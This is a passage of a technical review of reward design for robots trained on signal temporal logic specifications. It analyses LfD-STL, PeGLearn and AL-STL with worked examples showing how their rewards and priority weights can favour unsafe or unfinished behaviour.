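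For safety rules, averaging can be worse than the minimum. Under the same scaling, a run with distances of 5, 5, 1.05 and 5 scores 0.289, far more than either earlier run, although it came much closer to breaking the rule. Averaging can also misrank violations, which is more worrying. A robot that hits the obstacle at one of 100 readings and is otherwise at a safe distance has an averaged score of −0.001. A robot that spends 60 of the 100 readings at a distance of 0.98, slightly closer than the rule allows, scores −0.0012, so the collision counts as the milder violation. The minimum correctly ranks the collision as worse. According to *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* (2026), the developers of a later family of averaged scores acknowledge that a score based on the most critical moment is useful in safety-critical applications.

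Smoothing serves a different purpose. The exact score depends on one reading at a time, which makes it hard for optimisers that improve a plan by small adjustments. A common smooth substitute for the maximum is

(1/β) ln(e^(βa₁) + … + e^(βa_N)),

where a₁ to a_N are the margins and a larger β gives a closer fit. This formula always overshoots. If a robot stays 1.05 from the goal for four readings, every margin for "eventually within 1" is −0.05, but with β at 10 the smooth score is +0.089. The robot gets a passing score without ever reaching the goal. *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (2021) lists this loss of soundness as the price of the method.

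*A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) uses approximations that never exceed the true minimum or maximum. A positive score therefore guarantees once again that the run satisfies the formula, though some runs that satisfy it may get a negative score. *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures* (2024) uses a smooth average that has the same sign as the minimum. A safety engineer may also want the exact score to reach a certain margin. *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* notes that requiring this margin on a related averaged score guarantees that the exact score is positive, but not in general that it reaches the margin.

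Averaging is still popular for planning. *Quantitative temporal logic for safe and robust planning, learning, and control*, a 2026 thesis from Boston University, extends the method of Mehdipour and colleagues to unfinished runs and reports that the method found workable plans where min-max methods failed.

### Rewards that do not use the score

Two approaches from 2026 keep the formula but drop robustness as the reward. In *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026) turn the formula into a tube, a region of allowed states that moves and changes shape over time. Any run that stays inside the tube satisfies the formula. The robot earns a reward for being inside and a penalty for being outside, and its state includes the time, so it needs no other memory. But because training maximises the sum of these rewards,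 a robot could still gain by leaving the tube briefly if that let it stay nearer the centre later.

Bozkurt and colleagues try to maximize the probability of satisfying the formula. They convert the formula into an automaton with clocks, add the automaton's state to the robot's, and reward the robot at each step when the automaton is in a state that counts towards success. They prove that a policy with a return of 1, the highest possible, satisfies the formula with probability 1.

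They tested the new method in five simulated environments, from the cart-pole to a robotic hand. The full task was to visit one region and then another, return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit, and never leave the safe zone. The comparison learners trained on robustness and had access to past readings, either as a list or through a neural network with memory. They were competitive in one of the five environments when the task had no 30-step deadline. Adding the deadline sharply reduced their performance, while the new method satisfied the specification on all or nearly all runs. The new method is limited by memory, because each deadline still running may need its own entry in a list of fixed length, which was 50 entries in the experiments. It treats any obligation that doesn't fit in the list as a failure.

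## Inferring a reward from demonstrations scored by specifications

A robot that trains on a formula alone must learn by trial and error how to satisfy it. Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021) add demonstrations in *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*. Their method, LfD-STL, scores each demonstration against STL formulas and turns the scores into a reward for training the robot. The scoring provides the evaluation needed to address their warning about wrong rewards. Another of their 2021 papers, *Learning From Demonstrations Using Signal Temporal Logic in Stochastic and Continuous Domains*, extends the method to random dynamics and continuous states. Puranic describes both versions in the thesis.

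### From scores to rewards

The engineer supplies the formulas and a performance graph, in which an arrow from one formula to another gives the first priority over the second. A formula's weight is the number of formulas minus the number that come before it in the graph. With one hard formula ahead of one soft formula, the weights are 2 and 1, or 2/3 and 1/3 after scaling. (A later version learns the graph from the demonstrations.) LfD-STL then takes these steps:

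1. Compute the robustness of every demonstration on every formula, rescaled to a common range.
2. Multiply each demonstration's scores by the weights and add them, which gives one combined score, r.
3. Label a demonstration good if it satisfies every formula, and bad if it violates a hard one.
4. In a good demonstration with L states, give the l-th state a reward of (l/L) × r.
5. In a bad demonstration, give r to the states where the violation happens and nothing to the others.
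6. Rank the demonstrations by r, with the highest number for the best. Multiply each one's rewards by its rank, add them up state by state, and rescale the total.

In step 4, the 2020 version gives each state a share of 1/L in one place and l/L in another. Puranic settles on l/L. A later paper by the same researchers, *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023), also describes rewards that rise along a good demonstration.

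Step 5 is sensible because most of a failed run may be fine and may overlap with good runs. But it depends on identifying a state that is at fault. If a patrol robot violates a hard rule by not returning to an area in time, no single state is at fault.

Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, LfD-STL doesn't look for a reward under which the demonstrations are optimal. Puranic calls it "more of a heuristic solution". It is fast because it doesn't have to train a policy for every candidate reward, but the demonstrated behaviour isn't guaranteed to be optimal under the reward it infers.

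### A grid worked by hand

In a 3 by 3 grid, the start is at the bottom left, the goal is at the top right and an obstacle is in the centre. The hard formula is "always at least 1 move from the obstacle", and the soft one is "eventually less than 1 move from the goal". One demonstrator goes right twice and then up twice. Another goes right, up into the obstacle, then right and up to the goal.

The first run passes directly beside the obstacle, so its hard margin is 0. It reaches the goal, which scores 1, and its combined score is (2/3) × 0 + (1/3) × 1 = 1/3. The second run scores −1 and 1, which combine to −1/3. The first run is good, so its five squares get 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. The second is bad, so the centre gets −1/3. After multiplying by the ranks, 2 and 1, and dividing by the largest value, the reward looks like this:

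| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 0 | 1 (goal) |
| Middle | 0 | −0.5 (obstacle) | 0.8 |
| Bottom | 0.2 (start) | 0.4 | 0.6 |

If we add up the reward of each square the robot enters, with γ at 0.99, the safe demonstrated route is worth 2.75 and the route through the obstacle 1.66, so of these two the robot would choose the safe one. But the mirror-image route, up the left side and along the top, is just as safe and is worth only 0.97, so the reward ranks a collision above a safe route that nobody demonstrated. An obstacle that no demonstrator hit would get a reward of 0, the same as empty floor. In the warehouse example, this reward would therefore include no penalty for the staff door unless a demonstrator had driven over it.

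The robot can also earn more than it would on any of these routes by stopping just before the goal. If reaching the goal ends the run, the robot earns 1 there and nothing more. If it keeps pushing against the wall in the square before the goal, it earns 0.8 per step, which adds up to 80. Puranic says the design encourages a robot to satisfy the formulas quickly, but a longer run usually earns more because every recorded square has a positive reward. The robots in the thesis did reach their goals, so something in the training set-up presumably kept them from stopping early.

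One way to prevent this is to let the robot keep receiving reward at the goal. Staying there is then worth 100, more than staying anywhere else. This depends on using l/L rather than 1/L, because 1/L would give every square on the demonstrated route the same reward, and a robot could stop at the start and receive as much as at the goal.

The way the method combines scores creates two further weaknesses. First, a bad demonstration can have a positive combined score. Suppose a run scrapes an obstacle, with a hard margin of −0.1, and reaches the goal with a score of 1. The total is (2/3) × (−0.1) + 1/3, or about 0.27, so step 5 gives a positive reward to the state where the robot scraped the obstacle. Puranic writes that bad demonstrations have negative totals, but also acknowledges that a bad demonstration may rank above a good one, and relies on a correction during training. Using only the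 violated formula's score in step 5 would avoid the positive reward.

Second, the ranks give the worst demonstration the smallest multiplier. If someone records the good route three more times, the good runs have ranks 2 to 5 and the collision still has rank 1. The penalty on the centre square shrinks from 0.5 to 0.07, although the collision is just as serious.

### Memory and several goals

Step 6 produces one number per state, so the inferred reward depends only on the current state, although the scores depend on whole runs and the papers describe the reward as non-Markovian. For tasks with several goals, LfD-STL therefore trains a separate policy for each leg. It tries every order of visiting the goals, chains the policies together, and keeps the chain that scores best on the soft formulas. Unless the specification fixes the order, two goals have two possible orders and five have 120.

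Puranic tested this on a 7 by 7 grid with two goals and two demonstrations, both safe but slower than necessary. The robot learned to visit both goals while avoiding the obstacles, and its route combined parts of the two demonstrations.

### Random dynamics and continuous states

When actions can fail, the 2021 extension raises the reward along good demonstrations to pull the robot back towards them. It divides the combined score by the probability that every recorded move would have worked. If each move fails with probability p, this gives

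r / (1 − p)^(L − 1).

Each recorded state gets its usual share of this larger score, multiplied by 1 − p. The states the robot might have slipped into get a small fraction of that share.

The correction grows quickly with the length of the demonstration. If moves fail 20% of the time, it multiplies the score of a 5-state demonstration by 2.4 and the score of a 20-state demonstration by 69. A long detour can therefore receive far more reward than a short route that satisfies the formulas equally well. In the experiments, a cap on the largest reward limits this effect.

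The small rewards for neighbouring states can also be assigned to obstacles. In the 3 by 3 grid, a robot on the good route could slip into the obstacle at the centre, so the good demonstration gives the centre a small positive reward. The recorded collision outweighs this reward, but without that recording the reward would draw the robot to the obstacle. Puranic acknowledges this problem and again relies on the correction during training, or on more demonstrations.

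To test the extension, a user gave demonstrations by clicking through a 5 by 5 grid, without knowing that 20% of the moves would go wrong. After training on four of these demonstrations, the robot reached the goal in about 81% of 100 trials. Puranic doesn't report how many of the other trials ended at an obstacle, or how often the best possible policy would have succeeded, so it's unclear how many of the failures were due to the inferred reward and how many to moves going wrong.

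For continuous states, the researchers recorded eight drives of a simulated car controlled with a steering wheel and pedals or a keyboard. Six drives were good, one went through a pothole and one left the road. The formulas required the car to stay 3 units from hazards, remain in a 30 by 25 area, reach the goal and do so quickly. Two drives almost never pass through exactly the same state, so the method spread each reward over 20 random points around the recorded state. Most of the map still had no reward, so a neural network filled in the missing rewards.

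The network's predictions closely matched the road edges, hazards and goal. But its input included a label for each position, such as "obstacle" or "goal", so the network didn't have to infer where the hazards were from the driving. Puranic assumes a perception system would provide these labels. The experiment also stops at the reward map and gives no success or collision rate for a car trained on it.

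### The comparison with inverse reinforcement learning

The main evidence for LfD-STL is a comparison with maximum causal entropy IRL, a version of the maximum entropy method designed for random dynamics. The table lists the number of demonstrations each method used and its average running time. FrozenLake is a standard test in which an agent crosses a lake with holes in the ice.

| Task | Demonstrations, IRL | Demonstrations, LfD-STL | Seconds, IRL | Seconds, LfD-STL |
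|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5 grid | 70 | 3 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| 7 by 7 grid | 150 | 5 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| FrozenLake, 4 by 4 | 150 | 4 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| FrozenLake, 8 by 8 | 800 | 5 | 13.2 | 3.1 |
| Mountain-car | 10–20 | 2–3 | over 60 | 3.0 |

The demonstrations for IRL were all close to optimal, while LfD-STL used a mixture of good and bad ones. With random dynamics, IRL needed about 300 demonstrations on the 5 by 5 grid and over 1,000 on the larger lake. Even with 300 demonstrations, IRL gave a positive reward to an obstacle that LfD-STL correctly penalised, and it failed to recover the two-goal task.

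These differences are large, but the two methods didn't have the same information. The hard formula uses the robot's distance from the nearest obstacle, so LfD-STL has the location of every obstacle before any demonstrations. IRL has to infer from the demonstrations which squares to avoid. The comparison shows that a correct formula can replace hundreds of demonstrations, but not that LfD-STL would learn more than IRL from the same information.

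The researchers judged the rewards mainly by how closely they resembled a true reward of their own choosing, but that true reward can itself encourage the wrong behaviour. On the 5 by 5 grid, it is 2 at the goal, 0 on squares to avoid and 1 everywhere else. If reaching the goal ends the run and γ is 0.99, a robot that wanders forever on ordinary squares earns 100, far more than one that finishes.

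*Learning from Demonstrations under Stochastic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Kyriakis, Deshmukh and Bogdan, 2022) provides a more controlled comparison. It keeps maximum causal entropy IRL and adds the specification as a constraint, so the policy must imitate the demonstrator as well as possible while satisfying the formula. The formulas limit probabilities. One requires that the chance of being within one square of a hole never exceed 10%, and another requires at least a 90% chance of reaching a particular corner.

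Kyriakis and colleagues tested three formulas in each of two grids. The policies from ordinary IRL had negative robustness on all six formulas, while every constrained policy had positive robustness on all the formulas for its grid, including those it hadn't been trained on. Adding a formula to an existing IRL method can therefore make a large difference. This suggests that much of LfD-STL's advantage may come from the formulas rather than from how it assigns rewards. We can't say how much, because they didn't run LfD-STL or test how far the constraint reduces the number of demonstrations needed.

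In another FrozenLake test, Puranic inferred a reward from five demonstrations on one 8 by 8 map and used it to train agents on three maps with holes in different places. The agents learned to reach the goal on all three. The demonstrations contain no information about the new holes, so the agents' success must depend on what they learned during training, when LfD-STL checks the hard formulas again.

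### Does the training bonus preserve the best policy?

At every training step, LfD-STL evaluates the run so far on each hard formula and adds the sum of the scores to the reward. In general, this changes which policies are best, although Puranic says it "behaves similar to potential-based reward shaping", which would leave them unchanged.

For "always stay at least 1 unit from the obstacle", the score of the run so far is the smallest margin so far. A robot on open floor with a margin of 1 therefore gets a bonus of 1 at every step. With γ at 0.99, standing still forever is worth

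1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100.

The bonus would be harmless if runs never ended and every policy kept a margin of 1, because all policies would then collect the same 100. But LfD-STL ends a run when the robot reaches the goal, so the robot stops collecting the bonus. Suppose the goal is three moves away and has a reward of 10.

| Bonus at each step | Go to the goal | Stand still forever | Best choice |
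|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 0 | Go |
| Robustness of the run so far | 12.8 | 100 | Stand still |
| Discounted change in that robustness | 8.8 | −1 | Go |

The bonus can also change the best policy in a task that never ends. Suppose the only way to the goal is through a gap where the margin falls to 0.2, and the robot earns 0.5 per step at the goal before the bonus is added. Since the bonus uses the smallest margin so far, it stays at 0.2 after the robot passes through the gap. The robot then earns a total of 0.7 per step at the goal, less than the 1 it gets for staying on open floor.

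The last row of the table uses the form that does preserve the best policy. Write Φₜ for the sum of the hard scores after t steps. The bonus for the next step should be

γΦₜ₊₁ − Φₜ,

with Φ set to zero when the run ends. Standing still now costs 0.01 per step, or 1 in total. Going to the goal costs the same total, most of it on the last move, so the bonus no longer favours either choice.

The original shaping theorem covers potentials that depend only on the current state, but the smallest margin so far depends on past states too. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*. If the run ends at step N, the bonuses from step t onwards add up to γ^(N − t)Φ_N − Φₜ. The best policies stay the same if the expected value of this sum doesn't depend on the robot's action at step t. The corrected bonus meets this condition because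 Φ_N is zero and the robot's past already determines Φₜ.

Forbes and colleagues also describe a method that keeps the original bonus but gives the robot a penalty on the last step equal to all its earlier bonuses, adjusted for discounting. With a bonus of 1 per step, the penalty after a 100-step run is about 170. LfD-STL would need a time limit to use this method, since a robot that never finishes never receives the penalty. A large final penalty can also teach the robot at first that places near the goal are bad. To reduce this effect, Forbes and colleagues subtract the average bonus from each step.

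In *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021) use specifications, but no demonstrations, to give each state a potential. The potential reflects how well the state meets requirements for safety, reaching the target and comfort. They add the change in potential to a simple reward for reaching the target, and they tried the resulting policies on small physical race cars. They state that this addition doesn't change the best policy in undiscounted tasks that end. But their formula, as printed, leaves the final state's potential in the total, so the guarantee holds only if that potential is the same for every ending, for example zero.

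The error in LfD-STL's bonus mostly makes a robot too cautious, since the bonus rewards it for keeping its distance and not finishing. This is undesirable but not unsafe. Correcting the bonus has a drawback, though, because the robot's caution would then have to come from the inferred reward or from the rule for ending runs.

### Ending a run at the first violation

LfD-STL ends a run as soon as it violates a hard formula. In the 3 by 3 grid, this corrects the worst mistake in the inferred reward, even without the bonus. The route through the obstacle stops in the centre and is worth −0.1, less than the 0.97 for the safe route that nobody demonstrated. The rule also explains how the FrozenLake agents could avoid holes that weren't in the demonstrations.

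Ending the run at a violation acts as a penalty equal to the reward the robot would have earned afterwards. Nobody chooses the size of this penalty, and it can be too small. Suppose only the goal has a reward and a risky route is two moves shorter than a safe one. With γ at 0.8, which Puranic used for the slippery grids, the two extra moves make the safe route worth 36% less, so the robot will take the risky route whenever the chance of a violation there is below 36%. With γ at 0.99, the limit is about 2%. A discount factor chosen to help the robot learn can therefore affect how much danger it accepts.

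The rule can encourage violations if the rewards ahead are negative, because ending the run lets the robot avoid them. *DERAIL* (2020) includes a simple test for this. An agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the run. If every step earns 1, it should keep moving, and if every step earns −1, it should end the run at once. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the tendency to prolong a run survival bias and the tendency to end it early termination bias. LfD-STL's rewards along good demonstrations are positive, so its robots are more likely to prolong a run than to crash to end it. But a network that spreads the penalty from a recorded collision over a wide area could create a region where crashing early gives the highest total reward.

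Puranic says that the bonus and the ending rule make training faster and "possibly safer". The ending rule keeps a robot from continuing after a violation, but it takes effect only once the violation has happened. On a real robot, a specification that forbids collisions would end the run only after the robot had hit something, unless the engineers set the required distance large enough for the robot to stop in time.

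### What the method assumes

LfD-STL needs at least one demonstration that satisfies every formula, even if it is slow or clumsy. That demonstration shows that the task is possible under the specification and gives the method a route to reward. If every demonstration is bad, the rewards mark places to avoid but no places to reach. The method also assumes that the robot can observe the full state, and engineers must know the range of each score for the rescaling in step 1. If the dynamics are random, they must also estimate how often actions fail. Puranic suggests asking demonstrators how often the robot did what they intended, or replaying a demonstration and counting how often the robot leaves the recorded path.

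The most demanding assumption is that the formulas express the task accurately. If they don't, Puranic notes, the robot will learn to satisfy the formulas without achieving the goal. Two formulas in the thesis show how easy it is to make a mistake. One is meant to require a fast arrival, but it only requires that the time eventually be at most some limit. Every run satisfies this at the start, when the time is zero, however late it reaches the goal. The other, the only formula in the mountain-car test, requires the car's distance from the flag to become at most zero. A distance can't be negative, so even a perfect run has a robustness of 0, and under the rule for good demonstrations every state would get a reward of 0. The published results do distinguish slow runs from fast ones and show a useful mountain-car reward, so the software must have scored something slightly different from the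 printed formulas.

LfD-STL also fixes the reward before the robot starts to explore. Puranic and colleagues call this open-loop learning and acknowledge that the fixed reward may not be optimal. Their 2023 method updates the reward as the robot finds better behaviour.

Even if all the assumptions hold, LfD-STL doesn't prove that the trained policy satisfies the specification. The stated aim is a policy that meets every requirement. Puranic writes in a footnote that this would ideally involve verification, but "we just empirically check for consistencies". Such checks can't rule out violations.

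## How priorities between specifications are set, and when safety is traded away

LfD-STL combines each demonstration's scores into a weighted sum, so the robot's behaviour depends on the weights as well as the formulas. In the first version, engineers set the priorities by hand in a performance graph. Later versions infer the graph from the demonstrations, and the inferred graph can give safety less weight than speed.

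### From a graph to weights

A formula's weight is the total number of formulas minus the number of its ancestors, which are the formulas from which a path of arrows leads to it.

In Puranic's example with five formulas, arrows lead from φ₁ to φ₂ and φ₃, and from φ₂ to φ₅, while φ₄ has no arrows. φ₁ and φ₄ have no ancestors, so each has a weight of 5. φ₂ and φ₃ have a weight of 4, and φ₅ has a weight of 3. A formula that nobody has compared with the others, like φ₄, therefore gets the highest weight by default.

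The weights then usually go through the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each weight and divides each result by their total so that they add up to 1. In the example, φ₁ and φ₄ get 0.35 each, φ₂ and φ₃ get 0.13 each, and φ₅ gets 0.05.

A hand-drawn graph typically has a path from every hard formula to every soft one, which gives safety priority, but only by a small margin. With one hard formula ahead of four soft ones, the hard formula has a weight of 5 and each soft formula has a weight of 4. Softmax converts these to 0.40 for the hard formula and 0.15 for each soft one, or 0.60 for the soft formulas together. A run that breaks the safety rule, scoring −0.3 on it and 1 on everything else, then has a combined score of 0.47. It ranks above a run that scores 0.3 on all five formulas, which has a combined score of 0.3, even though the engineer drew the graph correctly. Each extra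 soft formula makes this worse because it reduces the hard formula's share of the weight.

### Learning the graph from demonstrations

Drawing the graph by hand becomes impractical when there are many formulas. Puranic and colleagues therefore developed PeGLearn (Performance-Graph Learning), which builds the graph from the demonstrations' scores in three steps:

1. For each demonstration, draw an arrow from one formula to another if the first scores higher by at least a small threshold, ε. Label the arrow with the difference.
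2. Average each arrow's label over all the demonstrations, counting a missing arrow as zero.
3. If two formulas have arrows in both directions, subtract the smaller label from the larger. Keep the larger arrow if the result is at least ε, and otherwise remove both.

For example, suppose one demonstration scores 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0.5 for clearance, its distance from obstacles. Its graph has an arrow of weight 0.4 from goal to clearance. A second demonstration scores 0.3 for the goal and 0.5 for clearance, so its arrow has weight 0.2 and runs from clearance to goal. Averaging each direction over the two demonstrations gives 0.2 from goal to clearance and 0.1 from clearance to goal. Subtracting the smaller from the larger leaves an arrow of weight 0.1 from goal to clearance.

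That is also the difference between the average scores, 0.6 for the goal and 0.5 for clearance. Apart from the effect of the threshold, PeGLearn simply ranks the formulas by their average scores. (This is why the final graph has no loops, although step 3 removes only loops between two formulas. In a longer loop, each average would have to be higher than the next, all the way round, and the threshold is too small to create an exception.)

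Some tasks, such as tying a surgical knot, are hard to express in logic, so Puranic and colleagues let human ratings replace robustness scores.

### How well the learned graphs work

The formulas for the simulated MiR100 covered reaching the goal, reaching it in reasonable time, avoiding obstacles, and keeping the forward and turning speeds within limits. The positions of the robot, goal and three obstacles changed in every run. Puranic and colleagues inferred a reward from the 30 demonstrations, half of them failures, and trained policies on it with two standard algorithms. They compared these with policies trained on a reward that experts had designed.

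| Training algorithm | Success with the inferred reward | Success with the expert reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 79% | 81% |
| D4PG | 90% | 93% |

With 100 trials per policy, differences this small could easily be due to chance. Matching an expert's reward with such mixed demonstrations is a good result. But the comparison doesn't show that the learned priorities were right, because nobody trained the robot with a different graph. Puranic and colleagues also report only success rates, so a failed trial could have been a collision or a slow run.

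In the small grid worlds, Puranic compared learned graphs with hand-drawn ones, and the policies succeeded in 80% and 81% of trials, respectively. Training there also followed LfD-STL in ending any run that violated a hard formula. This rule would limit the harm from a bad graph, so the test can't show how much the graph mattered.

The other main test compared the graphs with human judgment. One of the researchers recorded 15 drives of about 30 seconds each in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. The formulas required the car to stay near the centre of its lane, obey the speed limit and keep a safe distance from the car in front. Each of 146 online participants watched one of three batches of five videos, rated the driving on each rule and ranked the rules.

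The researchers measured disagreement as the share of the three ranks that differed. Average disagreement with the participants' rankings was 0.475 for PeGLearn, 0.660 for random rankings and 0.724 for a method that clusters the demonstrations. PeGLearn did significantly better than random rankings, but still got nearly half the ranks wrong.

The participants were also mostly judging how well the driver followed each rule. The survey asked how they would prioritise the rules if they were driving, but the results don't compare PeGLearn with those answers separately. The study is therefore evidence that PeGLearn describes driving somewhat as people do, but it doesn't show that PeGLearn can identify which rules matter most.

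### When poor performance counts as low importance

PeGLearn's weights depend on the assumption that demonstrators perform best on what they care about most. Puranic and colleagues explicitly assume that the demonstrations accurately reflect the demonstrators' intentions "in terms of performance", so they give every demonstration equal influence on the graph.

In this example, the demonstrations have average scores of 0.9 for reaching the goal, 0.6 for speed and 0.1 for clearance. The goal has no ancestors, speed has one and clearance has two, so the weights are 3, 2 and 1. After softmax they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The table compares the average demonstration with a run that is faster but hits an obstacle. The last column uses a hand-drawn graph that ranks clearance first, then the goal, then speed.

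| Run | Goal | Speed | Clearance | Combined score, learned graph | Combined score, clearance first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average demonstration | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| Faster run with a collision | 1 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.82 | −0.02 |

The learned graph ranks the collision above the demonstrations. Even with the worst possible clearance score, −1, the collision would get 0.77 and still rank above them.

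A low clearance score can have many causes besides indifference. In a narrow aisle, even the most careful driver can't score high on clearance, while almost anyone can score well on a generous speed limit. The scores also depend on how the engineer rescaled them. Clumsy demonstrators move the weights in the wrong direction, because the more often they hit things, the lower the average clearance score and the less a collision counts.

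The assumption that scores reveal preferences makes more sense when the demonstrator is skilled and free to choose. Puranic contrasts a cautious driver, who stays well below the speed limit and leaves a large gap, with an aggressive one, who speeds and overtakes. Their scores probably reveal their preferences, but a robot that learns from the aggressive driver shouldn't give safety a low weight just because the driver did.

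Puranic's analysis of surgeons shows how hard it is to infer priorities from performance. The data came from eight surgeons with different levels of experience using a da Vinci surgical robot. An expert had rated them on six criteria, including respect for tissue, which measures the force they used. Overall performance ranked above respect for tissue in the most experienced group's knot-tying graph, but not in the intermediate group's. Puranic suggests that experts focus on performance and flow because they perform many operations in a row, while trainees focus on quality. That may be right, but a lower rating for tissue handling doesn't show that experienced surgeons care less about it, and a robot trained using their graph would get less reward for being gentle.

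Puranic and colleagues prove that if one demonstration is at least as good as another on every formula, PeGLearn gives it a combined score at least as high. Any non-negative weights would guarantee this, even very bad ones. The proof doesn't cover trade-offs, such as the one in the table, where one run is faster and the other is safer.

### Rewarding balance between specifications

AL-STL, which Puranic and colleagues introduced in 2023 and later published in revised form, is the version of LfD-STL that updates the reward during training. It starts with a buffer that contains the demonstrations, and then repeats a cycle:

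1. Use PeGLearn to build a graph and a reward from the runs in the buffer.
2. Train a policy on that reward and record some new runs.
3. If the new runs are better on average than the stored ones, pool them all and keep only those that beat the old average.

The cycle stops when the buffer no longer improves. To decide which runs are better, AL-STL uses the "performance-graph advantage", which is

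(sum of the scores) − λ × (sum of the differences between every pair of scores),

where λ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The same quantity also serves as a bonus during training. The penalty on differences favours balanced runs. For example, scores of 3, 0 and 1 have the same sum as scores of 2, 1 and 1, but their differences add up to 6 instead of 2, so the second run is better. The sum is necessary too, because a run that scores −1 on everything is perfectly balanced.

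Puranic balances the formulas deliberately, and worries that if training concentrates on safety, the safety formulas "may overshadow" the soft ones and the robot may perform poorly on efficiency. In the ideal outcome, every formula has the same high score, so the graph has no arrows and all the weights are equal. In the FrozenLake tests, the three weights did converge to one third each, so the hard formula ended with no priority over the one about taking few steps.

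The range for λ is too wide when there are more than two formulas. With three, the objective is equivalent to

(1 − 2λ) × highest score + middle score + (1 + 2λ) × lowest score.

With three formulas, the first term is negative if λ is above 0.5, so a higher score on the best-satisfied formula lowers the total. With λ at 0.9, a run that fails all three formulas with scores of −1 gets −3, while a run that scores 2 on one of them and −1 on the others gets −5.4. For n formulas, λ shouldn't exceed 1/(n − 1). The robot experiments stay within this limit, using 0.9 for two formulas and 0.3 or 0.5 for three.

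### Does AL-STL keep improving?

Puranic and colleagues give a short argument that it does. Suppose the buffer holds N runs with an average of A, and M new runs have an average of A + k, where k is positive. Pooling them gives an average above A. Throwing out the l runs that score A or less raises the average further, to at least

A + Mk / (N + M − l).

They say this "proves that our algorithm improves the policy and reward in each cycle", but it proves only that the stored runs get better whenever the buffer changes, not that training will produce better runs. A good average over five new runs may be luck. The argument also relies on LfD-STL's assumptions that the formulas are accurate and at least one demonstration is fully successful, and on a further assumption that the robot keeps exploring.

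In simulation, the method worked well with five demonstrations per task. The table shows success rates in testing and how many demonstrations other methods used for the same tasks.

| Task | Success with 5 demonstrations | Demonstrations used by other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Move an arm to a target position | over 99% | 50 |
| Move a surgical tool to a needle | over 99% | 100 |
| Place a cube | 96% | 4 to 100 |
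| Open a door | 100% | 4 to 100 |

One of the five demonstrations for the cube had failed, and two of the five for the door had failed. AL-STL needs fewer demonstrations than most of the alternatives. The exception is OPIRL, a form of inverse reinforcement learning. It used between 4 and 16 demonstrations, but its training on the door was much less stable with 4.

The robot also found a behaviour that nobody had demonstrated. When the target for the cube was on the table, it pushed the cube there instead of picking it up. Puranic and colleagues present this as a strength, and I agree when the task is moving a cube. But none of the formulas for these four tasks concerned safety, so the results show that the robot can learn new ways to finish a task but don't show that those ways will be safe.

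### Why a sum does not keep a hard specification hard

AL-STL's objective treats all formulas alike, so violating a safety rule counts no more than an equally large failure to be quick. The table shows four runs with λ = 0.3.

| Safety | Goal | Speed | Sum | Sum of differences | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.24 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.24 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.92 |
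| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 |

The first run breaks the safety rule but still ranks above the last run, which satisfies every specification. It also ranks above the very cautious run in the third row and ties with a run that is perfectly safe but slightly too slow.

A larger λ helps here but doesn't solve the problem. With λ at 0.5, the unsafe run scores 0.8 and ranks below the balanced run, which scores 0.9. But it would still rank above a run that scored 0.2 on every specification, which would get 0.6 overall.

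The buffer can make the problem worse. If it contains five runs like the last row and training then produces five like the first, the new average is higher, so AL-STL keeps the unsafe runs and discards all the safe ones. No run in the buffer now satisfies every formula. When PeGLearn builds the next graph, the goal and speed are tied at the top and safety is below both, so the weights are 3, 3 and 1. After softmax, safety's share drops from one third to 6%. The average still rises from 0.90 to 1.24, which is consistent with the improvement argument.

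Two of the published experiments included safety formulas. In one, Puranic and colleagues trained a simulated mobile robot to reach a goal among eight hazard zones. Entering a zone had a cost of 1, and the formula required the cost to stay below 1. The robot reached the goal in 98% of trials, with a mean cost of 28%. In the other, a robot arm on a mobile base had to close a drawer without entering a risk zone. It closed the drawer in every trial, with a mean cost of 19%.

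The paper doesn't explain what these percentages measure. If 28% is the share of trials in which the robot entered a hazard zone, the robot reached the goal but broke the safety formula on the way in at least 26% of all trials. Some hazards may have been unavoidable because their positions were random. Policies trained on expert rewards had similar costs, so AL-STL was no worse than the usual alternative. Still, the robot didn't always avoid hazards, even though the formula required it to.

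### Strict priorities

The direct alternative is to rank the requirements and never trade a higher one for a lower one. Researchers call this a lexicographic ordering because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. Of the four runs above, the unsafe one ranks last under this ordering.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) derives such orderings for Markov decision processes from basic axioms about preferences. A policy then has two values, its probability of staying safe and its expected reward, and any improvement in the first outweighs any improvement in the second.

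This can be too strict. In the example below, a warehouse robot has three available policies, and the engineer subtracts a penalty for each percentage point of risk.

| Policy | Chance of a violation | Reward before the penalty | Penalty of 1 per point | Penalty of 10 per point | Penalty of 1,000 per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1% | 65 | 64 | 55 | −935 |
| Careful | 0.1% | 60 | 59.9 | 59 | −40 |
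| Parked | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A strict ordering keeps the robot parked because parking is the only policy with no risk. Most engineers would want the careful policy. A penalty of 10 would select it, but only because that number happens to be suitable. A more reliable method is to set a maximum acceptable risk, such as 0.2%, and pick the policy with the highest reward within that limit.

The ordering's top criterion also matters. If the ordering ranks runs first by their safety margin, rather than by whether they are safe, a run with a margin of 0.31 that achieves nothing beats a run with a margin of 0.30 that does everything else perfectly. The robot would keep moving further from obstacles and never do its task.

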